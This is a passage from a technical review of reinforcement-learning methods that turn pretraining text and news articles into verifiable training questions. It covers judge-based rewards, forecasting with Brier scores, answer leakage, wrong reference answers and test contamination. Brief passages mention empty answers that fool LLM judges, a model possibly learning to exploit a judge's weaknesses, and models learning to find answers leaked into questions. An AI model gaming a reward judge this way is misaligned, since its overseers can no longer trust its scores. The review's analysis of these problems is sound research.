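RLPT helped all three models, Qwen3-4B the most. Llama's improvement is less convincing because 63% of it comes from GPQA-Diamond, where its score rose from well below the 25% expected from guessing to just above that level. Llama may mainly have learned to give a usable answer.

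On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 46.0% after the cold start and 51.8% after RLPT. Ordinary RLVR after the cold start gave 52.5%, and RLPT followed by RLVR gave 54.3%. So RLPT's lead shrank from 5.8 points to 1.8 once both models had received RLVR.

Li and colleagues also added curated question-and-answer data to improve the model's reasoning, so the mathematics results don't come only from ordinary text. They don't state how much of this data they used. When the text is a question and the next segment is its answer, RLPT is close to ordinary RLVR with a judge.

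A cold-start baseline is not trained on any of the text used for RLPT. The 2025 experiments therefore show that the extra training helped, but they don't show that reinforcement learning on that text works better than continued pretraining on it.

### Results against continued pretraining

The ACL version adds the missing baseline. It also drops middle-segment prediction and no longer mentions adding curated mathematics data, although its diagram of the method still lists question-and-answer data among the sources. Li and colleagues started both methods from the cold-start model and used the same collection of 1 billion tokens. They then gave each model RLVR on the training problems from MATH. The figures are averages over eight tests, three general and five mathematical:

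| Model | Cold start | Continued pretraining | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.0 | 38.5 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7 | 56.9 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.4 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after RLVR | 41.9 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after RLVR | 61.9 | 60.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, after RLVR | 35.9 | 36.4 | 38.2 |

The paper's main result is that RLPT beat continued pretraining by 4.6 points on Qwen3-8B, but 1.8 of those points come from continued pretraining making the model worse. The order of training probably contributed to this decline. Unlike in the Webscale-RL tests, the raw text came after the fine-tuning and could undo some of it.

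The lead over the cold-start model is smaller but shrinks less after RLVR, from between 2.5 and 2.8 points to between 2.2 and 2.4. For Qwen3-8B, the average lead on the three general exams grew from 3.1 points to 3.7. Its lead in mathematics fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and all of the remainder came from AMC23, where it amounts to three problems out of 40. These results are the best evidence that RLPT teaches something that later RLVR doesn't. However, the RLVR stage used only mathematics problems, so RLVR on general questions might have closed the gap on the general exams too.

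The ACL version also reports a higher score on Qwen3-1.7B (42.6) than RPT (39.0) or RLP (37.6). Li and colleagues reran RPT, and it left the model slightly worse than the cold start. They took the RLP results from the original RLP paper, so that comparison is less exact.

They did not test the mixed fine-tuning that beat both RPT and sentence prediction in experiments by Tang, Fang and colleagues.

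RLPT's most obvious drawback is the amount of compute it needs. One pass through the billion tokens took 51 GPU-hours with continued pretraining and would take 26,126 with RLPT, about 512 times as many. The actual RLPT run covered only 6% of the data and took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. RLPT also did better than continued pretraining when both used equal GPU-hours, but continued pretraining was lowering the scores, so the cold-start model with no further training would have been a stronger baseline.

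### How much depends on the judge

The empty answers that Zhao and colleagues used to fool other judges might also fool RLPT's judge, a risk Li and colleagues acknowledge. The risk may be lower because RLPT's judge sees the prediction and the true continuation but not the text before them, and Zhao and colleagues found judges harder to fool when the question was missing.

The choice of judge made little difference. After 128 steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 41.7% with gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as its judge, and 41.1% and 41.5% with judges of only 1.7 and 1.5 billion parameters. Comparing two short texts may be easy enough for a small model, or accurate marking may matter little because the model mainly learns to reason before it answers, as it seemed to with RLP. A run with random rewards would help distinguish these explanations. The runs were also short, which gave the model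 little time to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

The published examples suggest that the reward is most meaningful when the text contains a mathematics problem with a checkable answer. One example comes from a web page of solutions to school problems, where the problem is to find how many legs a hen, six dogs and seven palpigrades (tiny arachnids) have in total. The preceding text shows that the answer must leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The model checks the five proposed answers and correctly predicts that the next sentence will give 82 as the answer. The example in the 2025 version is also mathematical, the last step in working out a Fourier transform. Li and colleagues note that only a small part of pretraining text contains strong reasoning.

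*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) compares longer predictions with the true text by measuring how similar the model's internal representations of the two are. This needs no judge and gives partial credit for near misses, but it might also give partial credit to a sentence that says the opposite about the same subject.

The judge in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* also rewards matching the original text. The paper reports that Llama 3 8B averaged about 38% on five reasoning tests after the full training sequence, which includes RLVR, compared with 12% after RLVR alone. But the sequence also included fine-tuning on thoughts written by gpt-oss-120b, which brought large gains by itself. In a separate method from the paper, the judge instead rewards continuations for quality, safety or factual accuracy, because the original text may be poor, unsafe or wrong. Such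 a judge could accept several of the continuations in the bank example. But for quality and safety, the document no longer provides a reference answer, so the reward depends much more on the judge's assessment.

### Masked words without a judge

*PretrainZero* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the judge by hiding much shorter passages. The same model picks a word or short phrase to hide in a Wikipedia paragraph, then tries eight times to restore it, and a rule checks for an exact match. The reward for picking is the share of failed attempts, or zero if all eight fail, so the highest reward is 0.875, for a mask that the model restores only once.

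Letting the model pick mattered because simpler selection methods did badly on ordinary text. When Xing and colleagues selected high-entropy tokens, as RPT does, training on Wikipedia collapsed until the attempts in each group were either all correct or all incorrect. Unpredictable words like the "40" in the bank passage probably caused the collapse. This experiment tests RPT's approach on general text more directly than RPT's original experiments, which used competition mathematics.

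Xing and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 2,000 steps. They then gave it RLVR on general questions from WebInstruct-verified:

| Training before RLVR | MMLU-Pro before RLVR | MMLU-Pro after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.94 | 58.80 |
| Continued pretraining on Wikipedia | 29.21 | – |
| Random masks | 55.21 | 58.62 |
| Masks picked by the model | 60.37 | 61.15 |

RLVR on general questions made training on random masks redundant and cut the lead of chosen masks over the untrained model from 8.43 points to 2.35. Continued pretraining again looks like a faulty baseline, since training on more Wikipedia text shouldn't make a model forget so much.

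Under PretrainZero's instructions, masks should cover names or other entities and have short answers that are as unique as possible. In a published example about a racehorse, the missing word is "stakes", as in "stakes events". PretrainZero can therefore check answers without a judge, but it mostly loses the explanations that made whole sentences attractive targets.

### Masking and reordering worked solutions

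Mathematical solutions offer another way to check longer reasoning by rule. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Gao and Ke, 2025) introduced MR-RLVR, which turns written proofs and calculations into two tasks.

In the masking task, the model fills in missing formulas or theorem names. A program called MathRuler compares each answer with the original and falls back on textual similarity where necessary. The reward is the average score over a random selection of the blanks. Unlike Golden Goose, the task doesn't give the model a list of options.

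In the reordering task, the model receives the steps of a solution in random order and puts them back in order. The reward is the share of steps in the right position. Both rewards give partial credit. Neither needs a judge model, but preparing the data does require other models. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the calculations to remove repeated checking, and DeepSeek-R1 chose the formulas to hide and divided the solutions into steps.

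One published reordering example is a six-step proof about integrals. Call the steps A to F in their original order:

| Order given by the model | Steps in the right position | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F | 6 | 1 |
| A B D C E F | 4 | 0.67 |
| B C D E F A | 0 | 0 |

Steps C and D each establish a condition that E needs, and neither depends on the other, so the second order is an equally valid proof. The third order is correct except that it puts the opening step last, and it receives no reward.

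A published masking example has a similar problem. The missing formula adds two binary numbers, but the model combined them with XOR, which compares binary digits one by one. Wang and colleagues mark this as wrong, but the model's equation is true. The two numbers never have a 1 in the same place, so XOR gives the same result as addition.

Wang and colleagues trained two small models on 20,000 of these tasks, followed by ordinary RLVR on 5,000 problems with checkable answers. The baseline received only RLVR:

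| Test | Qwen2.5-3B, RLVR | Qwen2.5-3B, MR-RLVR | R1-Distill-1.5B, RLVR | R1-Distill-1.5B, MR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.63 | 6.30 | 18.70 | 19.43 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.03 | 2.76 | 15.94 | 17.24 |
| AMC23 | 36.13 | 40.82 | 62.30 | 63.01 |
| MATH500 | 63.30 | 65.87 | 78.05 | 78.51 |

The paper's main result is an average relative gain of 9.86%. Nearly half of this comes from Qwen's score on AIME 2025, which rose from 2.03% to 2.76%, a gain of less than a quarter of one question on the 30-question exam. The average gain is 2.2 percentage points for Qwen and 0.8 for the other model. However, Qwen's chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in eight attempts fell from 17.29% to 15.43%.

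MR-RLVR also had the advantage of training on four times as many additional examples. The 5,000 RLVR problems came from the same set, so the model may already have seen their solutions with only some formulas missing or the steps out of order. The results don't separate the effect of masking from that of reordering. Wang and colleagues also tested only problems with final answers, so it's unknown whether the models got better at writing proofs, even though proofs were part of the training data.

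## Turning news reports into forecasting questions

A forecasting question is asked as of a date before an event, and a later news report supplies the answer. For example, on the evening of the second day of the bank run, the question could be which institution, if any, will lend to the bank by the end of the next day. The article about the run gives the answer, the central bank. Any other accurate report would give the same answer, even if worded differently, so the reward depends much less on the writer's choices than it does when a model predicts the next sentence of an article.

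A language model has no information about events after its training text ends, so a trainer can ask it to forecast later events that have already happened and score the forecasts immediately.

### From article to question

Most earlier work took its forecasting questions from prediction markets, sites where people bet on or predict future events. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue for using other sources. People write market questions by hand, so there are few of them, and each site favours certain subjects. Most are also yes-or-no questions, which a model can often answer correctly despite bad reasoning.

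They instead collected 248,321 English-language articles from CC-News, a public archive that stores copies of news pages month by month. Forbes, CNN and three other outlets published the articles between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions per article, each with background, a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. Each answer had to be one to three words long and appear word for word in the article. In one published example, the question is who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

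Another model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, threw out questions that the article didn't clearly settle and picked the best remaining one from each article. More than 40% of the questions it picked contained the answer, even though this was against the instructions. Llama rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a simple text search removed the rest.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek-V3 | 744,963 |
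| Judged valid | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After repairing answer leaks | 150,500 |
| After removing numeric answers | 62,279 |
| Resolved since January 2024 | 52,183 |

The validity check and the filter on answer type each removed about 60% of the questions that reached them. These steps would remove a question about how much money a bank will lose, though amounts were among the easiest answers to write ordinary short-answer questions about. People's names make up about 45% of the answers, and places another 20%.

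When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the source articles, it answered 95% of the questions correctly. This shows that the articles support the answers, but not that the answers were ever uncertain. Of the five training examples in the paper, three concern events scheduled for after April 2025, when the last training article appeared: a climate summit, a G20 summit and the release of a film. Their answers are announced plans, not outcomes. A fourth asks which country will receive water from the Lesotho–Botswana transfer scheme, and the answer is Botswana. (The paper shortens its examples, so the original wording may be less obvious.)

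Hindsight also gets into the questions through what they assume, which no text search would catch. A question from the validation set asks which country will face a new 25% American tariff by 30 July 2025, so the model answering it can infer that there will be one. The words "if any" avoid this in the bank question above, but a model writing questions from an article about the loan could easily leave them out.

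### How later information leaks into a search

A forecaster needs recent news, but a search engine restricted to pages from before the question's date can still return pages that reveal the answer. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested such date filters on 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google's filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's.

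Some pages had changed since their listed publication date, and others carried a wrong date. The list of related stories on a 2016 article about North Korean missiles revealed the answer to one question by mentioning a launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 revealed the answer to another because it mentioned no war.

On 93 yes-or-no questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, the model gpt-oss-120b made no better forecasts with leak-free pages than with no pages. With the leakiest pages, its average Brier score, an error measure explained below, fell from 0.242 to 0.108. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a search engine may also rank old pages using later information, a subtler problem that filtering the pages can't easily fix.

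One remedy is to add more filters. BLF, the agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), limits its search and other tools by date, uses a model to look for leaks, and blocks the sites that settle the questions. A safer method is to save the search results while the question is still open. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this every two days for 150 market questions. When they repeated the searches after the events, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters.

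Chandak and colleagues' system retrieves passages from a stored collection of about a million articles instead of using a search engine. It uses only articles published at least a month before the question's deadline. Even with this gap, retrieval raised accuracy by 9% to 18%, depending on the model.

The one-month gap works only if the deadline is right, and newspapers sometimes report events late. For about 30% of the draft test questions, a web search gave a date more than a month from the deadline in the question. Chandak and colleagues corrected for this in the test set but not in the training set, because of the cost. Some training questions therefore probably came with passages that already reported the answer.

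### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are rarely certain, so a good one needs a probability as well as an answer. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Calibration isn't enough by itself. If the answer to half of all questions is yes, a forecaster that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

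The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that a bank will fail by Friday scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank fails and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it survives. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

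Chandak and colleagues adapted the score to questions without a list of options. The model names one answer and gives its probability, q. It then receives

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, or
- −q² if it is wrong.

Higher is better in this version. The full reward adds another point for a right answer.

One question asked who would wear the yellow jersey after stage eight of the 2025 Tour de France. The trained model answered Tadej Pogačar, with a probability of 60%, and was right. Its Brier term was 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and adding 1 for the correct answer would give a reward of 1.84. If Pogačar had lost the jersey, the reward would have been −0.36.

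Under this formula, reporting an honest probability earns the highest average score. If Pogačar's true chance was 60%, the average Brier term for reporting q is 0.6 × (1 − (1 − q)²) − 0.4 × q², or 1.2q − q². That comes to 0.27 for a report of 30%, 0.36 for 60% and 0.27 again for 90%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so it doesn't change which report is best.

The extra point matters on hard questions. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, the Brier term can earn it at most 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero it gets for saying nothing. A model trained on the Brier term alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% when the extra point was added. A model rewarded only for right answers made poorly calibrated forecasts.

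Even so, each event happens only once. If events have a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 100% will earn more reward than a forecast of 70% on about seven questions in ten. The reward favours the 70% forecast only on average over many questions.

### What OpenForecaster learned

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the 52,183 questions, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each prompt included up to five news passages, and a small judge model compared the answers. The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, took about 1,000 GPU-hours to train.

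They tested the filters by training on three versions of the data. With 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model got worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to find the answer in the question. With 30,000 questions that had gone only through the leak repair, it improved. With just 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, it improved even more. Leaks therefore harmed the model as well as wasting training time, and they may do the same in other methods that generate questions by machine.

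The main test had 302 questions from five other outlets about events between May and August 2025, after Qwen3's release. OpenForecaster-8B answered 33% of them correctly. It had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but less accurate than several other large models. It had the highest accuracy on 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark. Its confidence also became better calibrated on ordinary tests such as MMLU-Pro.

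It is hard to tell better forecasting from closer reading of the question, as one published example of a model's improvement shows. The model was asked who would give Harvard a week to hand over records. Before training, it answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, because the news passages named her. Late in training, it used a mention of the Secretary of State in the question's background to correctly answer Marco Rubio.

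The paper also gives conflicting figures for how much the logical consistency of the model's forecasts improved. In consistent forecasts, for example, the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but the detailed results give 15% and 4%.

As with multiple-choice training, the format of the training questions mattered. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 news questions raised accuracy on similar questions from 19.3% to 22.4% but did not help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on yes-or-no questions had roughly the opposite effect.

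### Replaying the news in Forecast-Dojo

OpenForecaster is given its news passages, whereas a human forecaster looks for evidence and changes their mind as more arrives. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an environment in which a model can practise searching for evidence and revising its forecasts on past events. It holds 18.8 million CC-News articles and 1,568 events from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model starts at an early date, searches the articles published so far, gives a probability for each possible outcome, and then repeats the process at a later date. Because the archive is fixed, researchers can replay the same event with any model.

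A stored archive can still leak later information. About 59% of the articles are dated by their stated publication date, but the archive may have copied the page later, after an update. Using the copying date for every article would be safer, since a copy can't contain anything added after it was made, but some news would then appear late. Ye and colleagues instead had a language model look for leaks in the evidence for each event.

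They tested 12 models on 230 events. Being able to search improved every model's Brier score, but none matched the market's own prices. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, against 0.498 for the market. (These scores add up the squared errors over all the possible outcomes, so they run from 0 to 2.)

### AlphaBet's comparison

Several of the same researchers then used Forecast-Dojo for reinforcement learning. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model searched for its own evidence and made forecasts on several dates before each event. The event's final outcome determined the reward for each forecast.

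For comparison, they rebuilt the OpenForecaster pipeline with newer articles and newer models, and trained the same GLM model on 52,183 questions, as many as in the original. They also tried BLF, which has the model keep a running record of its beliefs but doesn't train it.

| GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.6 | 0.731 | 51.3 | 0.612 |
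| BLF | 45.8 | 0.671 | 51.1 | 0.592 |
| OpenForecaster pipeline | 42.8 | 0.765 | 52.6 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2 | 0.668 | 53.2 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates | 50.5 | 0.626 | 57.9 | 0.528 |

AlphaBet did much better with about 2% as many events. On Forecast-Dojo, the rebuilt OpenForecaster had a worse Brier score than the untrained model and barely beat giving every outcome the same probability, which scores 0.771.

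The comparison favours AlphaBet, though, because its training used the same search tools and the same kind of market question as the Forecast-Dojo test, while OpenForecaster's used neither. OpenForecaster also gives only one answer, so Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes, about seven on average. This meant its forecasts couldn't show that two candidates were almost equally likely. OpenForecaster's Brier score did improve on FutureX.

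The result still counts against the idea that converting more news will produce better forecasters. People wrote AlphaBet's questions before anyone knew the answers, and the news served only as evidence. Running AlphaBet's method on the 52,183 converted questions would show whether the questions or the training made the difference.

Most of AlphaBet's improvement came from giving better probabilities rather than finding better articles. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. It was 0.035 lower when neither model had any articles, so better use of the evidence explains less than half of the 0.06 difference. Giving a model the articles AlphaBet found, instead of those the untrained model found, lowered its Brier score by only 0.01 to 0.02.

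Both OpenForecaster and AlphaBet omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the bank has an 80% chance of surviving, and the rollouts give probabilities close to that. If the bank fails, the squared error changes with the forecast about four times as fast as if it survives, so the rewards are about four times as spread out. Dividing by the standard deviation would therefore give failures a quarter of their proper weight, and training would pull the forecast towards 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4), or about 94%.

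Experiments with GLM-4.5-Air agree. Including the division worsened the final Brier score from 0.673 to 0.763 when the reward was the Brier score, and from 0.687 to 0.779 with a logarithmic reward. Accuracy didn't change significantly. (About half of the first difference comes from forecasts that the scoring program couldn't use.)

### Questions that news can't settle

The method needs a later report, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. Reuters and the Associated Press also block the crawler that CC-News relies on, and both archives described here keep only English-language articles. Ye and colleagues dropped 148 of the last 378 candidate events for the Forecast-Dojo test set because the archive had too little evidence about them or the evidence revealed the outcome.

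Other events get plenty of coverage without producing a clear answer. Chandak and colleagues rejected test questions with more than one correct answer, such as which company invested in a firm in a month when several did. They also left out long written forecasts, because it isn't clear how to grade them. A forecast of how a bank run will unfold, and why, would be more useful than the name of the lender, but a grader couldn't check it against a single fact in a later article.

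We can check whether a bank will fail by Friday if the question defines failure, for example as the regulator closing the bank. It is harder to check whether an earlier loan would have saved the bank, because the central bank lent on the third day and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. There is no way to check whether the bank ought to be rescued. A pipeline could generate questions about whether the central bank will rescue it, or whether most economists in a survey will approve, and news reports could settle both. But a model could learn to predict both perfectly without learning whether the central bankers and economists are right.

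## Wrong answer keys, contaminated tests and memorised sources

Every converted question takes its reference answer from a document, and usually nobody works out the answer independently. If the reference answer is wrong, training rewards a mistake. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability if the training data contained test questions or the model memorised the relevant documents during pretraining.

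### How reference answers go wrong

Sometimes the source is mistaken or out of date. Suppose the bank later corrected its reported loss from 40 million to 45 million. The original article would still support the answer "40 million", and the Webscale-RL pipeline would keep the question because it checks answers only against the source document.

In other cases, the model that writes the question misreads the source. It might give the share of deposits that stayed in the bank (60%) instead of the share that left.

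A question can also have several right answers when the model can't see the source document. "Which bank lost 40% of its deposits in two days?" has one answer for someone reading the article, but other banks may have lost as much just as quickly. A model that correctly names one of them gets no reward.

### Measured error rates

Audits of machine-written questions have found error rates from about 2% to 16%. The highest rate comes from *BharatSynthQA* (2026), a set of questions that a model wrote from passages about Indian temples. Three people each rated the same 200 answers, and 15.8% of their ratings were "incorrect". The developers then kept only the question-answer pairs that a judge model gave full marks for correctness, so the finished dataset probably has fewer errors.

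*MemBuilder* (2026) used machine-written questions about long dialogues for reinforcement learning. Three graduate students found 8 wrong answers in a sample of 100. Six were mistakes with dates and times, and two combined information from different conversations in ways the text didn't support.

Two test sets did better. In *IRB* (2026), about 95% of 200 questions passed every check, and only one had several right answers. In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026), 98.2% of 110 reference answers were acceptable.

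The raters for *BharatSynthQA* and *MemBuilder* compared answers with the source text. They could catch misreadings of the source but not mistakes in it, and they could easily overlook other right answers. These audits therefore probably understate the errors that matter when the questions are used without the source.

Questions written or checked by people also contain errors. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes a test in which two people had to agree on each answer, yet a further check found real problems with 2.8% of a sample of 1,000 questions. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%).

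*Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) describes an audit of multiple-choice science questions used for RLVR. Of the 720 physics questions, 524 (73%) were kept unchanged. Some faulty questions listed part of the question as an option and marked it as correct. However, the audit also removed questions on which its two checking models disagreed, so some of the other 27% may have been correct.

Combining datasets exposes some errors. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) merged WebInstruct-verified, NaturalReasoning, MegaScience and a fourth collection. They found identical questions with conflicting reference answers but don't report how many.

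A check that takes less work is to see whether a strong model ever agrees with the reference answer. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes using this check on a collection of science and mathematics questions after its developers noticed wrong answers. One attempt by gpt-oss-120b matched about 80% of the reference answers, and four more attempts matched another 8%. The remaining 12% are a mixture of wrong answers and hard questions, which this check can't separate. A wrong answer also passes if the strong model makes the same mistake, which is quite likely when many web pages repeat the error.

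### Random checking errors

Suppose a verifier rejects a right answer with probability a and accepts a wrong one with probability b. If the model is right with probability p, it can earn a reward by being right and accepted, or wrong and accepted. Adding the two gives

expected reward = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and the verifier rejects correct answers at rate a and accepts wrong ones at rate b. With a perfect verifier, the expected reward is p. Errors add a constant, b, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. They also multiply the difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers by 1 − a − b.

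Suppose a correct answer is marked wrong with probability a = 0.2, and a wrong answer is marked correct with probability b = 0.1. If one way of reasoning gives the right answer 60% of the time and another 20%, their expected rewards are 0.52 and 0.24. The difference shrinks from 0.40 to 0.28, but the better reasoning still earns more. If a + b = 1, both earn the same, so the model can't learn from the reward which is better. If a + b is greater than 1, the worse reasoning earns more.

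GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by (1 − a − b) / standard deviation. With the same error rates, this gives:

| Chance of being right | Difference without errors | Difference with errors | Share of rewarded answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
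| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 89% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 47% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.26 | 7% |

Errors do the most damage on hard questions. When the model is right 1% of the time, 93% of rewarded answers are wrong. The reward still favours correct answers on average, but the model needs many more rollouts to learn from it.

Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with randomly altered rewards. Accuracy rose when a + b was below 1 and fell when it was above 1. Their theory predicts that random errors only slow learning down, but a run of limited length can end before the model catches up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists their final scores for 1 − a − b = 0.3. The model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections, and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

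The formula doesn't predict every model's behaviour. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, a rate at which the formula predicts slower learning.

### Consistently wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer produces the same error every time, so more rollouts don't average it out. Suppose the reference answer to the question about the bank's lost share is "60%", but the correct answer is "40%". In eight attempts, the model answers "40%" five times, "60%" once and something else twice. Only the "60%" attempt earns a reward. Its advantage is +2.65, and the five correct attempts each get −0.38.

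If no attempt gives "60%", the question has no effect on training. Wrong answer keys therefore do the most harm when they match mistakes the model already tends to make. Converted questions are likely to include some of these keys, because the model that wrote the questions and the model in training may misread a passage in the same way.

Zhu and Kang tested this kind of error by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics questions whose reference answers were the model's own wrong answers. When every reference answer was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on AIME problems than after training on correct answers. When 10% were wrong, a rate within the range found in the audits, it scored about 1.5 points lower on average. That loss is tolerable, but it is as large as some of the gains reported for converted questions.

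The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, because it already tended to give the wrong ones. So a rising reward isn't evidence that the reference answers are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows more generally that trainers can't reliably detect wrongly accepted answers from what they observe during training, and need separate audits of correctness. Changing the algorithm didn't solve the problem. With half the reference answers wrong, five modified versions of GRPO still finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

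Real mistakes also lowered scores. Models trained on the corrected BIRD examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than those trained on the originals. This was a severe test, since 62% of the originals needed correction.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous than either kind. In controlled arithmetic experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that consistent errors that rejected correct answers mostly delayed learning, while consistent errors that accepted wrong answers could stop or reverse it.

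### Learning from random rewards

If a verifier ignores the answer and rewards half of all attempts at random, then a = b = 0.5. By the formula, the model should learn nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B nevertheless improved greatly on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | +29.1 |
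| Matching the model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance | +21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data ended. Rewards not based on the correct answer changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

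Zhu and Kang dispute the result for wrong answers. They rechecked the same dataset and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, either because the reference answer omitted a valid alternative or because the checking program didn't recognise an equivalent answer. After they removed these, the gap between training with wrong and with correct reference answers was wider than Shao and colleagues had reported. But their finding doesn't explain the gain from random rewards, which don't use reference answers.

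A revised version of the paper by Shao and colleagues attributes that gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. They argue that the limit acts unevenly and strengthens whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code that it can't run. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Random and wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

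*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the model itself also matters. Two versions of OLMo-2 were trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed, so luck in which rollouts earned rewards can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the improvement may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the standard chat formatting, and that much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to that level.

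These findings weaken many of the results for converted questions, because most of the experiments used Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 also used Qwen. A control run with random rewards would show how much of an improvement depends on the questions. Gains on Llama, such as the 3.8 points that RLPR added over a rule-based verifier, are harder to dismiss.

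### Contaminated tests

Test questions circulate on the web and in textbooks, which also supply the text converted into training questions. Contamination can therefore enter through the new training data or already be in the base model.

*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.45 million RLVR questions with 14 mathematics tests and found 36,148 near-copies of test questions, about 2.5% of the RLVR questions. That is a lot compared with the size of a test like MATH-500, which has 500 questions. Some datasets included whole benchmarks, such as OmniMATH, which was also used to train RPT and RMT.

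The usual filter for shared runs of words catches exact copies but misses most rewording. Suppose a test contains this question:

> A bank with 100 million in deposits loses 40 million in two days. What share has it lost?

A pipeline might produce this one from another page:

> Depositors withdraw 40 million from a bank that held 100 million. What percentage is gone?

The longest run of words the two questions share is "40 million", so the filter would keep the second even though it has the same numbers and answer.

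Filters that compare meaning catch more, as Fan and colleagues found with NaturalReasoning. Huang and colleagues also compared meanings but counted only matches with at least 90% similarity. They still saw many overlaps at around 80%, particularly where someone had turned a multiple-choice question into an open one. Changing a question's format, as several of the methods deliberately do, therefore helps to hide its origin.

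A stricter filter can remove too many factual questions. A copied mathematics problem is clearly contamination, but any good article on a subject contains facts that an exam might ask about. Removing every training question about those facts would remove much of what the model is supposed to learn.

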